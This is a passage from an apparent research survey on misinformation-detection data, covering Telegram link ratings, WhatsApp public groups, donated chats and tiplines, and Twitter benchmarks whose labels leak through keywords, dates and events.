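| Höldrich and colleagues | German-language conspiracy chats, up to 2022 | 37% of rated links | NewsGuard score below 60 out of 100 |
| Herasimenka and colleagues | Pushshift channels, October 2018 to September 2019 | 38% of posts linking to a listed site | one of 94 misleading sites, as opposed to 14 professional ones |

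Golovin's team compared a sample of 861,000 Telegram links with the links in all tweets from 21 September 2022. Most of the Twitter links went to sites with reliability scores above 0.6. The gap between the platforms is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the comparison uses one day of Twitter links and a decade of Telegram links. TeraGram's pro-Trump and QAnon seeds may also have raised the share of low-rated links in its English chats.

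The 0.6 threshold is also a problem because it comes from NewsGuard, and Lin and colleagues warn that it means something different on other scales. Among the sites they collected, 80% of those rated by the fact-checkers fall below 0.6, compared with 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media. Fox News and MSNBC fall below the threshold on Lin's own scale. The 60% figure therefore includes links to two of the biggest American news channels and does not measure the share of links that lead to misinformation.

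The German figure describes an archive whose creator chose chats for their conspiracy content, and Höldrich and colleagues say that the figure does not apply to Telegram as a whole. They used it to check that the archive contained the kind of discussion they wanted to study. They also compared it with the share of untrustworthy links among those posted on Twitter by politicians from the far-right party AfD, which was 8.3%.

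They also call their estimate a lower bound on the amount of misinformation, because it leaves out messages without links. But the estimate counts every accurate article on an untrustworthy site as misinformation, so it could be too high or too low. If only 20% of the links to those sites led to false articles, those links would make up about 7% of all rated links.

The Oxford study found that misleading links were concentrated in fewer channels than links to professional news. The 435 channels that shared misleading links averaged 175 such posts each, compared with 101 for the 1,258 channels that shared professional news. Posts with misleading links had about four times the odds of being forwarded, but got 14% fewer views after adjustment for factors such as audience size. Pushshift's extremist seed channels may have affected these numbers.

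Testing detectors on channels outside the training data is especially important because a few hundred channels may supply all the "misinformation" examples.

### The case for rating sites

Fact-checkers concentrate on viral claims, but a site rating also covers articles that nobody has checked, so ratings work at a scale that fact-checking cannot match. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* used site ratings to compare seven social media platforms. On most of them, it collected all the posts it could find from January 2024 that linked to rated news sites.

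The six sets of ratings broadly agree, even though the raters used different criteria. Lin and colleagues found correlations between the sets of 0.32 to 0.86. But raters can disagree sharply about individual sites. Media Bias/Fact Check gave the left-wing site Common Dreams 0.75, while the fact-checkers gave it 0.03. Lin and colleagues point out that merging the ratings reduces the effect of any one rater's quirks but keeps any bias that all the raters share. The sets are also not fully independent, because the Iffy index is based on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings.

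Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025), in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, found that NewsGuard's ratings and coverage had been relatively stable since 2022, particularly in the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Canada. Complexity Science Hub's summary of the study, *NewsGuard* (2025), reports that manual checks in the US, the UK and Germany found almost no news sites with substantial traffic missing from NewsGuard. The researchers also thought it unlikely that NewsGuard was biased against conservative sites, and attributed those sites' lower scores to weaker editorial practices.

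The same team advises using the full score instead of dividing sites into trustworthy and untrustworthy. A site that drops from 61 to 59 has hardly changed, but all its links move to the other class. Keßler's three classes have the same weakness at their boundaries of 0.33 and 0.66, and the team acknowledges that continuous scores would be better. Training a detector to predict the score itself would penalise small errors, such as confusing 0.65 with 0.67, less than large ones, such as confusing Reuters with Natural News.

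### Messages without links and sites without ratings

Site ratings cannot label a message that has no link. TeraGram contains 655 million links in 5.95 billion messages, so at least 89% of its messages have none. The original Northside Alert post would be among them. Many messages with links are also unlabelled because nobody has rated the site. In the Oxford study, only 3% of posts with links pointed to a site on either list, and these posts made up less than 1% of all messages from that year.

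Messages with links to news sites often contain a headline or a summary of an article. A detector trained only on these messages would get few examples of the personal comments and unsourced rumours that are common elsewhere on Telegram.

Coverage is also uneven between countries. About 76% of the sites in NewsGuard's database are American, according to a conference presentation, *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025). Lin's scores cover mainly American media. Golovin's team judged the scores' coverage of Russian and Iranian sites too poor to use, so the team analysed only the English chats, which left out most of TeraGram.

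Telegram is a mainstream service in Russia and Iran, but in Western countries it appeals more to particular subcultures. The high share of low-rated links in English chats may be due to those subcultures rather than to Telegram itself. Testing this would require ratings of Russian and Iranian news sites by people who know those countries' media.

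## WhatsApp data from public groups, donated chats and tiplines

WhatsApp chats have no public history like a Telegram channel's, so researchers depend on users for access. They can join public groups through invitation links, ask people to donate their chats, or collect messages from a tipline, a phone number to which users forward messages they want checked.

If someone copied the Northside Alert post into a WhatsApp group of eight relatives, researchers would not find that copy by monitoring public groups. They could get it through a donated chat if one of the eight agreed to take part and the group was active enough, or through a tipline if one of them doubted the post and sent it in.

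### Three Brazilian datasets from public groups

For *FakeWhastApp.BR*, Cabral, Monteiro and colleagues (2021) searched the web for invitation links and joined 59 political groups with at least 100 members each. They collected messages from July to November 2018, around Brazil's general election, and labelled only texts of more than five words that appeared more than once. For *COVID19.BR*, Martins, Cabral and colleagues joined 236 groups in the same way in 2020 and selected messages containing words such as "covid", "cloroquin" and "vacina".

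*WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (dos Santos, Reis and colleagues, 2026) draws on a larger archive of public groups, which were found mainly through political keywords. The team randomly sampled 950 messages from about 80,000 that mentioned vaccines.

| | FakeWhatsApp.BR | COVID19.BR | WhaVax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | July–November 2018 | April–June 2020 | 2020–2023 |
| Groups | 59 | 236 | 932 |
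| Messages before selection for labelling | 282,601 | 228,061 | 80,257 (vaccines only) |
| Labelled messages | 5,284 | 2,043 | 950 |
| Misinformation | 2,193 (42%) | 865 (42%) | 286 (30%) |
| Annotators | a specialist | two computing students and a sociologist | four medical specialists |
| Agreement score | none | none | 0.62 |
| Best F1 for misinformation | 0.73 | 0.77 | about 0.74 |
| F1 if every message is flagged | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

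The headline result for WhaVax is a macro F1 of 0.79. The table instead gives an F1 of 0.74, calculated from the published precision and recall for misinformation alone, which makes it easier to compare with the other two results. GPT-5.1 achieved this score after receiving eight labelled examples. It found 94% of the misinformation, but only 61% of the messages it flagged were misinformation. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, had the best macro F1, and its precision and recall for misinformation were both about 71%.

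An F1 of 0.73 on FakeWhatsApp.BR is less impressive given that flagging every message scores 0.59. In a separate test on 1,057 messages, one of the best detectors found 76% of the misinformation but also flagged 23% of the other messages. At those rates, if 1% of messages were misinformation, about 3% of the detector's flags would be correct.

Short texts that accompany a recording, a picture or a link make up 71% of the misinformation the detector missed. One message, for example, just tells people to listen to what a well-known priest says before they vote. The annotators searched the web for the missing media and labelled such messages according to what they found, but the detector had only the text.

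When Cabral's team kept only messages of at least 50 words, F1 rose to 0.87. Martins and colleagues report a similar rise, from 0.77 to 0.85. However, this filter removes 71% of the messages in FakeWhatsApp.BR. Misinformation also tends to be longer than other messages, so it probably makes up a larger share of those that remain, which raises F1 even if the detector is no better. *Detection of Misinformation about COVID-19 in Brazilian Portuguese WhatsApp Messages* describes a later neural network that reached 0.83 on the COVID-19 task without the filter.

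### What the annotators called misinformation

In FakeWhatsApp.BR, "misinformation" includes false statements and unprovable claims that are imprecise, biased, alarmist or harmful. It also includes links to informal election polls, because Brazil's electoral court had banned such polls. A detector can therefore score higher by learning shortcuts such as flagging the phrase "vote and forward". Martins and colleagues used much the same labelling rules but left out the one about polls.

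The medical specialists who labelled WhaVax seem to have used a narrower definition of misinformation than FakeWhatsApp.BR does. One message celebrates rioters in Brussels, denounces "genocidal vaccines" and urges readers to break everything down. The specialists did not label it misinformation, but 17 of the 20 models did. Under the rules for FakeWhatsApp.BR, it would probably have counted as misinformation.

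Only dos Santos and colleagues report how well their annotators agreed. They used Fleiss' kappa, which compares the agreement between annotators with the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The published figures imply the following votes:

| Specialists who voted "misinformation" | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 204 | 82 | 84 | 138 | 442 |
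| Share of pairs of specialists who agree | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

Averaged over all 950 messages, two specialists agreed 82.5% of the time. Of all the votes, 36% were for misinformation, so two people voting at random in those proportions would agree with probability 0.36² + 0.64², or 53.9%. Kappa is the observed agreement above chance, divided by the most it could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.825 - 0.539}{1 - 0.539} \approx 0.62$$

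This is respectable for a difficult task, but the specialists still disagreed about 304 messages, nearly a third of the dataset. They tied on 84, which dos Santos and colleagues counted as non-misinformation. Counting the ties as misinformation would have raised its share from 30% to 39%. Sampling error on 950 messages is only about three percentage points, so the treatment of ties matters more than the size of the sample.

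None of the three papers reports testing a detector on messages from a collection other than the one it was trained on. Cabral and colleagues argue that WhatsApp needs its own training data because a detector trained on Twitter or Facebook may do badly there. That is plausible, but a detector trained on WhatsApp messages from a 2018 election may also do badly on WhatsApp vaccine rumours from 2021. Testing this would require relabelling some messages under one set of rules, because otherwise part of any drop in the score would be due to the different labelling rules.

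### How people donate their chats

*Synopsis* (2025) notes that private groups carry the overwhelming majority of WhatsApp messages. Garimella and Chauchard (2024), in *WhatsApp Explorer*, describe a tool that lets a member of such a group share its messages with researchers. In India and Brazil they used it in person:

1. A field worker visits a potential donor, explains the study and leaves a flyer with instructions for withdrawing.
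2. If the person agrees, they scan a QR code using the WhatsApp function that links a phone to a computer.
3. The field worker's screen lists the person's groups. The tool preselects those with at least four members and at least 15 messages in the past two weeks, and the donor can deselect any of them. Nobody can select the other groups or one-to-one chats.
4. The tool uploads the last two months of messages from the chosen groups. If the donor agrees, it also collects new ones every night for two more months and then disconnects.

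The field worker may see the names of groups but not their messages. Software replaces names, phone numbers and email addresses with codes, and the team deletes the key that links the codes to people. The software also blurs faces in images, except in widely shared images that contain no personal data. Images stay on the server unblurred while the tool compares them across groups to find the widely shared ones. Staff then check for identifying details that the software missed.

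Consent is the weakest part of this arrangement, because one person agrees to share a conversation that belongs to everyone in the group. Half of the groups donated in the Indian pilot had at least 104 members. Garimella and Chauchard acknowledge the problem and rely on anonymisation, since asking every member would be impractical. Anonymisation reduces the risk to the other members, but their messages are still stored on a researcher's server without their knowledge.

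### Who donates and who does not

In August 2023, Garimella and Chauchard asked randomly selected people in a district of Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, to donate their WhatsApp chats. Fewer than 15% did, despite a fairly large payment. More than half of those contacted were ineligible because they had no smartphone or mobile data, or used WhatsApp too little, so the donation rate among eligible people was more than twice as high. Young men were almost three times as likely to donate as people overall.

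In Brazil, the researchers asked people whether they would donate their chats. In the southern city of Blumenau 25% said yes, as did 18% in the state of Pernambuco. The share who actually donated would probably have been lower.

Because random sampling was so expensive, the team switched to quotas. Many field workers each recruit a few donors near their homes to fill a set number of places for each demographic group. This ensures a mix of donors but hides refusals, because field workers replace anyone who refuses with a willing person of the same age or religion. If people in extremist groups refuse more often, the quotas will not correct for it.

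Donors withheld few of the groups they were allowed to share, but the tool's rules excluded far more. Brazilian donors had 23 groups on average and could donate five, while Indian donors had 16 and could donate about three. Donated data therefore cover roughly a fifth of these people's groups and none of their one-to-one conversations. The small family group that received the Northside Alert post would qualify only if its members had sent a lot of messages that fortnight.

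### Misinformation among donated viral messages

Two studies have used the tool to examine messages that WhatsApp marks as "forwarded many times", meaning they have passed through a chain of at least five forwards. Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2025), in *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, collected them in India, Indonesia and Colombia. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, used a much larger set of donations from villages in Uttar Pradesh.

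| Place | Donors | Groups | Viral items labelled | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A village in Jharkhand, India | 31 Hindu men | 164 | 604 | 158 (26%) |
| Indonesia | 74 university students | 97 | 177 | 53 (30%) |
| Colombia | 75 people, mostly from a research database | 140 | 610 | 64 (10%) |
| Uttar Pradesh, India | 3,500 villagers | 5,953 | 2,019 | 401 (20%) |

In both Indian samples, a single professional fact-checker did the labelling, so there is no agreement score. For Uttar Pradesh, Liu and colleagues say they annotated 2,019 items, but their category counts total only 1,777: 401 items of misinformation, 111 of hate speech, 116 of propaganda and 1,149 normal ones. If the other 242 had no label, misinformation would be 23% of the labelled items.

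The differences between countries are weak evidence about the countries themselves, because the samples were not representative. The Indonesian sample consisted of students, and the Colombian one may have overrepresented educated, left-leaning people. In the Indian village, no Muslims took part, although they are a significant part of the population and 44% of the misinformation there was anti-Muslim. The donated chats show what circulated among Hindu men, and nobody knows whether other rumours were circulating among their Muslim neighbours. The quotas for Uttar Pradesh covered age, caste and religion but not gender.

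Garimella and colleagues found that fact-checkers had already covered 60 of the 158 misinformation items in India, 17 of the 53 in Indonesia and 20 of the 64 in Colombia. That is 35% overall, even though these were viral messages, the kind that fact-checkers look for. Labelling messages by matching them to published fact-checks, as Kalkbrenner's team did on Telegram, would therefore miss about two thirds of this misinformation even if the matching were perfect. Nearly half of the misinformation was also video, which a text-based detector cannot process.

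### A tipline during the 2019 Indian election

*Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) compares messages sent to Checkpoint, a tipline that the organisation PROTO ran during India's general election, with messages from more than 5,000 public political groups. People sent the tipline 88,662 text messages and 48,978 images from March to June 2019. The group data contain 668,829 texts and 1.3 million images from the same period.

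A program grouped near-identical images and texts with similar meanings into clusters, sometimes across several Indian languages. The overlap between the two collections depends greatly on where the count starts:

| Starting from | Also found in | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Images shared at least 100 times in public groups | the tipline | 67% |
| Texts shared more than 100 times in public groups | the tipline | 23% |
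| All clusters of images sent to the tipline | public groups | 25% |
| 257 clusters of checkable claims sent to the tipline | public groups | 93% |

The 25% figure for images and the 93% figure for texts come from differently selected samples, so the gap does not show that texts overlap more than images. The image figure includes pictures that only one person sent in. For texts, the team considered only the 559 clusters, out of nearly 21,000, that had at least five different versions of a message, and a journalist then picked out the 257 that contained a checkable claim. A claim with five versions is already popular, and popular claims are the most likely to also appear in a public group.

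### Are public groups a fair guide to private ones?

Public groups are by far the easiest to study, so it would be convenient if they resembled private chats. The argument that they do has three premises:

1. The messages that circulate in private chats also appear in public groups.
2. Misinformation is about equally common in both and concerns the same subjects.
3. It is worded in much the same way, so a detector trained on public groups will also work on private chats.

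The tipline data support the claim about shared messages, but only for popular ones. Almost all the claims that people sent to Checkpoint in many versions were also in public groups, but three quarters of the image clusters were not. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that some of the unmatched content came from smaller groups or one-to-one chats, though it could also have come from public groups that the researchers had not joined. The matches are ambiguous too, because a tipline doesn't record where people saw the messages they doubted, and a person who sent in a rumour may have read it in a public group.

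There is less evidence that public and private groups have the same mix of content. Researchers often find public groups by searching for political ones, as with FakeWhatsApp.BR, and dos Santos and colleagues warn that their groups may over-represent politically engaged people. Only about 9% of the donated groups in India and Colombia were explicitly political, and none in Indonesia were. In Colombia, local news and advertisements each made up more than a fifth of the viral messages.

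But political messages also reached other kinds of group. In the Indian village, caste-based and Hindu nationalist groups were 13% of the donated groups but supplied 40% of the viral messages. A collection of political groups might therefore contain many of the same rumours as the donated chats and still give a badly wrong estimate of how common those rumours are.

The share of misinformation is higher in FakeWhatsApp.BR (42%) than in donated chats (10–30%), but this does not establish that public groups contain more of it. The figures come from different countries and years, and the Brazilian one includes polls and unprovable claims. A fair comparison would apply the same labeling rules to public and donated messages from the same place and month.

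None of these studies tests the premise about wording, because none trains a detector on messages from public groups and then tries it on donated chats. The experiment would be fairly easy in India, where researchers already have both kinds of data, although someone would have to label public messages from the right period. A good result on text would still not show that the detector works on videos.

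Public groups are therefore a reasonable place to look for claims that are already widespread, but a poor basis for estimating how much misinformation an ordinary user receives. This bias resembles the popularity bias of Telegram crawls, but it comes from how researchers choose groups rather than from following forwards. The argument also relies on too sharp a distinction between public and private groups, since a donated group with 104 members is hardly an intimate conversation and may have a public invitation link.

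### Prevalence, training data and early warning

Of the three sources, only donated chats could support an estimate of how common misinformation is in ordinary use, and existing studies do not yet provide one. About 1.4% of the messages in the Uttar Pradesh data were viral. If a fifth of those were misinformation, viral misinformation would make up about 0.3% of all messages. That is a minimum for these groups, because nobody has checked the other 98.6% of messages. If just 1% of those were also misinformation, the total would be about 1.3%, and more than three quarters of it would be in non-viral messages, which researchers did not label.

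A random sample of 2,000 donated messages would be enough to estimate the share containing misinformation to within about half a percentage point if the true share were near 1%, or somewhat less precisely if misinformation is concentrated in a few groups. But annotators would have to read ordinary conversation between people who never agreed to take part. Liu and colleagues say that privacy restrictions prevented them from classifying all their messages. Viral messages raise fewer privacy concerns because many people have already seen them, but that also makes them unrepresentative. Even a random sample would describe only the groups that donors were willing and able to share.

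WhaVax contains a random sample, so it supports an estimate for a narrower population, the vaccine messages in its public groups. Between 30% and 39% of those messages were misinformation, depending on how ties are counted. FakeWhatsApp.BR cannot support such an estimate because it includes only repeated texts.

Public groups are the best source of training data for text-based detectors. The three Brazilian datasets have 8,277 labelled messages in total, 3,344 of them misinformation, and other researchers can obtain them. The donated collections have only a few hundred examples of misinformation each, many of them videos, and would be more valuable for testing whether detectors trained on public groups work elsewhere. The journalist who labelled the Checkpoint messages recorded whether each cluster contained a claim worth checking, not whether the claim was true, so these labels could train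 a model to pick out claims for fact-checkers.

Tiplines are the most promising source of early warnings. When people sent Checkpoint many versions of a claim, half of the submissions arrived within about five hours on average, so a fact-checker could notice a surge the same day. About half of the images that appeared in both the tipline and the public groups reached the tipline first. For the 10% of images shared most in the groups, the figure was about 80%.

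In the same study, only 39% of image shares and 32% of text shares in public groups came after somebody had sent the item to the tipline. If most of the popular images really reached the tipline first, we would expect a much higher percentage for images, unless a few extremely popular ones were exceptions. Kazemi and colleagues do not explain the difference. The lower figures are a safer guide to how many shares a warning could have prevented, but even they would be too high unless fact-checkers responded instantly.

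A detector might give an earlier warning by predicting from the text alone which messages will spread. *Detecting Misinformation Virality on WhatsApp* (Nascimento, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.98 for separating viral from non-viral messages, and 1.0 for misinformation. Scores this high are hard to believe as forecasts, since a message's spread also depends on who forwards it and what else is in the news. Copies of test messages in the training data could explain them, as could a shortcut the model learned. Training on earlier messages and testing on later ones would be more convincing.

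Tiplines have since become more common, and WhatsApp has encouraged fact-checkers to set them up, according to *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025). They still depend on somebody doubting a message, so if all eight relatives believe that the water is contaminated, none of them will send the message in. Garimella and colleagues found that other group members had corrected at most two of the 275 items of misinformation in the three-country study. Some people may have had doubts but kept quiet to avoid embarrassing a friend, and a tipline gives them a private way to check.

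## Twitter datasets in which a word or a date reveals the label

Researchers still train and test detectors on Twitter collections that are up to ten years old. In several of them, a program can predict most of the labels from a few common words or from the date, without assessing what the tweets claim. To measure how widespread this problem is, Thibault and colleagues gathered 75 misinformation datasets and tested the quality of 45, of which 36 contain tweets or other short claims and nine contain longer texts such as news articles. They checked whether common words predict the labels, whether dates do, and whether anyone could judge the claims.

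### Forty words that predict the label

The keyword test works as follows:

1. Remove words such as "the" and "of", and list the 40 most common words that remain in the dataset.
2. Describe each claim only by its use of these 40 words.
3. Train a random forest on these descriptions. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a tweet contains "vaccines", and then votes for a label.
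4. Compare its macro F1 with the score for guessing at random in proportion to the class sizes, which is about 50%.

Of the 26 claim datasets with published scores, six failed: IFND (82%), MM-COVID (77%), TruthSeeker (67%), Twitter16 (66%), Twitter15 (62%) and CoAID (61%). Six of the datasets of longer texts failed too, and two of them scored 92%. Some words almost give the label away:

| Dataset | Word | Claims labelled true | Claims labelled false |
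|---|---|---|---|
| IFND | fact | 17 | 9,367 |
| IFND | viral | 59 | 2,812 |
| MM-COVID | clinic | 134 | 0 |
| TruthSeeker | Biden | 44 | 10,620 |
| TruthSeeker | Harris | 0 | 2,584 |
| TruthSeeker | Trump | 6,229 | 3,651 |
| Twitter16 | Steve | 0 | 15 |

The true claims in IFND, a collection of Indian news, come from news outlets, and the false ones come mostly from fact-checkers' columns. The words "fact" and "viral" in the false claims probably come from the fact-checkers' headlines, so a detector can learn to recognise fact-checks rather than false claims.

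TruthSeeker's problem comes from how its makers found the tweets. *The Largest Social Media Ground-Truth Dataset for Real/Fake Content* (Dadkhah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the dataset, which has more than 180,000 labelled tweets. According to the University of New Brunswick's *TruthSeeker 2023* page, the team took 700 true and 700 false statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, wrote search terms for each one and downloaded matching tweets. Crowd workers then judged how closely each tweet agreed with its statement. A tweet that agrees with a false statement counts as false.

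The dataset's labels depend on 1,400 verdicts, each applied to an average of about 130 tweets. If every chosen statement about Kamala Harris is false, all the tweets that repeat those statements are labeled false, and her name becomes a sign of misinformation. A detector trained on this data could flag an accurate report of one of her speeches. Similarly, "pfizer" and "michigan" always appear with false labels, and "marijuana" and "wealth" always appear with true ones.

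Only 44 of the 10,664 Biden tweets are labeled true, which is odd because a tweet that contradicts a false statement about him should count as true. Perhaps very few tweets in the data contradict those statements, or the survey may have used the PolitiFact label of the statement, which the dataset also contains, instead of the label of the tweet.

Developers still use these datasets. In *FakeZero*, Essahli, Sarsar and colleagues (2025) describe a browser extension that puts a red banner under suspicious posts on Facebook and X. They report a macro F1 of 97.1%, using five collections for training and testing. These include TruthSeeker and ISOT, one of the news datasets with a score of 92% in the keyword test. All of ISOT and LIAR, a set of political statements, went into the training data, so the test posts came from the other three collections. Given the published sizes of those three, at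 least 59% of the test posts must come from TruthSeeker.

The team removed near-duplicates before splitting the data at random, but differently worded tweets about the same PolitiFact statement could still end up in both the training and test sets. Keeping all the tweets about a statement in the same set would show how much this affects the results.

### The date inside a tweet's number

Every tweet has a unique number, and since November 2010 Twitter has based that number on the time of posting. It counts the milliseconds since then, multiplies by 2²² and adds a small amount that distinguishes tweets sent in the same millisecond. Between August 2011 and May 2018, the numbers had 18 digits. Two tweets from that period with the same first three digits have numbers less than 10¹⁵ apart, so the time between them is less than

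$$\frac{10^{15}}{2^{22}} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{8}\ \text{milliseconds} \approx 2.8\ \text{days}$$

In *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021) gave a random forest only these three digits. Twitter15 has 1,490 tweets in four classes of equal size (true, false, unverified and non-rumour), so guessing would score 25%. The forest reached a macro F1 of 80.1% on this dataset, compared with 83.5% for the best of nine language models that read the text.

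Thibault's team repeated the test with only true and false labels and got 85.6% on Twitter15 and 95.9% on Twitter16, a similar dataset of 818 tweets. The class sizes suggest that they counted the ordinary tweets as true. For claims that came with a date instead of a tweet number, they used the number of days since the earliest claim in the dataset.

The date reveals so much about the label because the true and false tweets come from different periods. For Twitter15, researchers searched for tweets about rumours that the websites Snopes and Emergent had examined, and took ordinary tweets from Twitter's free data stream. A live stream yields tweets only from the days when someone records it, while a fact-checking archive goes back years. If a team recorded ordinary tweets during one week in May and took rumours from the previous two years, a detector could label almost every tweet from that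 week correctly from the date alone. This would explain why Pelrine and colleagues could identify Twitter15's ordinary tweets with an F1 of 99.4% from two digits that narrow the date to about four weeks.

Most detectors don't take a tweet's number as input, but they do take its words, and some of those depend on the date. "Clinton" and "Trump" were especially common during the 2016 US election campaign, and no tweet containing either name is labeled "true" in Twitter15 or Twitter16. A text-based detector can learn from this never to label a tweet "true" if it names either candidate.

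### One label for a whole event

Collecting tweets by event produces a related shortcut. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) found that Twitter15 has 80 tweets about the death of the actor Paul Walker, all labelled true, and that 78 of them contain his name. In Twitter16, the word "Steve" similarly points to the false label, because one false story about Steve Jobs appears in 12 identical copies and five near-copies.

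Labelling tweets by event also creates errors. Snopes rated a claim about the crash of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 false because the picture was fabricated. The search for related tweets found one that linked to a genuine Reuters photograph, and this tweet was given the claim's label, "false".

Wu and Hooi retested eight existing detectors after putting all tweets about an event on the same side of the train-test split. The best accuracy fell from 90.2% to 44.3% on Twitter16 and from 89.2% to 42.8% on Twitter15. Both results are still better than guessing, but much of the original performance must have come from recognising events.

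One proposed detector also uses what each account has posted elsewhere in the dataset, which raised accuracy by an average of 14% over the best competitor. This helps because most accounts in these datasets post tweets with only one kind of label. The detector therefore relies on information about the account instead of the event, so it has some of the weaknesses of source-level labels.

### Claims that nobody can judge from the text

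The third test is about whether a claim is answerable. Eight people, three of the survey's authors and five colleagues, examined 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, or about 42 from each. They used three categories:

| Category | Example from the instructions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable from the text | Bill Clinton's death was ruled a homicide by poison | names the person and the event |
| Answerable with a web search | a law lets people go running during Spain's state of alarm | someone could find the law |
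| Not answerable | COVID-19 cases are going up because testing is going up | gives no place or date |

All eight annotators put at least half of the claims they assessed outside the first category, as did a language model that assessed another 8,700. The task is therefore often impossible for a detector that reads only the text.

Thibault and colleagues set a threshold of 75% answerable claims, which they consider generous. Even with a search, only five of the 29 datasets met it: FEVER, FEVEROUS, HoVer, FaVIQ and Climate-Fever. None of the five is a collection of tweets. Most contain claims that people or programs wrote from Wikipedia text or search questions, and such claims tend to name their subjects. A tweet, like the Northside Alert post, often relies on context that its text leaves out.

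Unanswerable claims limit the score that a detector can honestly reach. If a share *a* of the claims is answerable and the detector gets all of these right, while guessing correctly on a share *g* of the others, its accuracy is

$$a + (1-a)\,g$$

If half the claims can be answered from their text and the two labels are equally common, accuracy is limited to 75%. To reach 95%, a detector would have to get 90% of the unanswerable claims right. Their text doesn't contain enough information for that, so the detector is probably using something else that predicts the label in that dataset, such as the topic or a politician's name.

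This argument is weaker for large language models, which may have memorized a fact-check of the same claim during training. Some unanswerable claims are easy to guess because they sound absurd. When Thibault's team tested a language model with web search, whether a claim was answerable barely predicted whether the model would judge it correctly. A few correct answers to unanswerable claims therefore prove little, but if a detector trained on one dataset keeps getting them right, it has probably learned a shortcut.

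### What the tests can miss

The survey could run the date test on only 19 of its 45 datasets because the others do not include dates or tweet IDs. TruthSeeker could not be tested, although its tweets span 13 years.

The test is also less precise for recent tweets. Since May 2018, tweet numbers have had 19 digits, so the first three digits narrow the date to about four weeks instead of three days. CMU-MisCOV19, a COVID-19 dataset that passed the test, was collected on three days in 2020, including 15 and 24 June. Tweet numbers from both of these June days start with 127, so the test could not have distinguished them. Using a fourth digit would solve this.

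The cut-offs are a matter of judgement. Three datasets, ClaimsKG, FibVID and X-Fact, scored about 62% on the date test. The survey's summary table marks all three as failures, but its text describes them as much better balanced. Results near the 75% threshold for answerable claims are also uncertain, since a sample of 42 claims gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

The annotators also disagreed on almost a quarter of the claims that more than one of them had rated. Thibault and colleagues averaged a strict score, which counts these disputed claims as unanswerable, and a generous score, which counts them as answerable. They did not use a majority vote because it could overrule one annotator who had correctly noticed a second possible meaning that everyone else missed.

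Very uneven classes can also hide a shortcut. About 93% of the claims in CoAID are true, and a program that always answers "true" would have a macro F1 of 48.3%. The random forest got the same score on CoAID in the date test, which suggests that it chose the more common label almost every time. CoAID passes the test, but this is weak evidence that its dates are unrelated to its labels.

A dataset can pass the keyword test and still contain other shortcuts. PHEME, a collection of tweets about breaking news, passed the test, but the best accuracy fell from 69.2% to 43.4% when Wu and Hooi separated its events.

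Removing the most obvious clues to the label may not help much either. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined ISOT, which takes its true articles from Reuters and its false ones from unreliable websites. A classifier given only each article's subject category scored a perfect F1, because the true and false articles share no categories. Verma removed the categories, the name "Reuters" and all duplicates, but F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. With the 1,000 most informative words removed, F1 was still 0.926.

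The remaining clues are spread throughout the articles' style. Verma tested three ISOT-trained models on the political statements in LIAR, and none did better than always choosing the most common label. Removing specific words from the training articles would not have fixed this, because ISOT's two classes came from different publishers.

### Why collections of tweet numbers shrink

Many Twitter datasets contain labels and tweet IDs but no text, because Twitter's rules restricted how researchers could share tweets. Anyone using such a dataset has to request each tweet from the platform. The request fails if the author has deleted the tweet or made the account private, or if the platform has suspended the account. The number of tweets that can be retrieved therefore falls every year.

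As with deleted Telegram messages, uneven losses also change the balance of classes. In an invented example, a dataset starts with 1,000 false tweets and 1,000 true ones, and each year it loses 15% of the remaining false tweets and 5% of the remaining true ones. After five years, 444 false tweets and 774 true ones are left, so the share of misinformation has dropped from 50% to 36%. Two teams that download the same dataset three years apart cannot compare their scores directly, because they tested on different tweets.

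X's API restrictions make even the surviving tweets harder to download. Thibault's team could not run the keyword test on datasets that had only tweet IDs, but they could still run the date test, because an ID shows when a tweet was posted even if the tweet is no longer available. AntiVax, a dataset about COVID-19 vaccines, passed the date test with a score of 46.8%, but the survey has no keyword score for it.

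### Repairs and newer datasets

Pelrine and colleagues suggested keeping the false tweets, which are hard to find, and replacing the true ones with other true tweets from the same days as the false ones, so that the date would no longer predict the label. They expected to collect the replacements through Twitter's academic API, but X's restrictions now hinder this. They also acknowledged that giveaway words in the false tweets would be harder to fix.

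Separating events is much easier, because Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME all include event numbers. Researchers who still use these datasets have little excuse for splitting them at random. But separating events does not correct wrong labels or add missing context.

Some newer datasets provide the context that many tweets lack. LIAR-New, a collection of PolitiFact claims, labels whether each claim can be judged from its text, so researchers can exclude those that cannot. It passed both the keyword and date tests, but the full dataset missed the 75% threshold. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) presents a dataset of 3,000 PolitiFact claims with the speaker and date of each. Three annotators read the accompanying evidence and removed passages that revealed the verdict. The work took 20 to 25 minutes per claim, or more than 1,000 hours in total, which helps explain why larger datasets are rarely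 edited this way.

Evidence can also reveal the label if it appeared after the claim. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) worked out when web pages in AVeriTeC, a dataset of claims with evidence, first appeared. Of the pieces of evidence with a reliable date, 19% were newer than the claim. A language model was right 84.4% of the time with all the evidence and 78.2% with only the earlier evidence. They attribute about half of the difference to hindsight. Much of the rest is probably due to having less evidence, since many pages had no usable date and more than half of the claims were left with no evidence.

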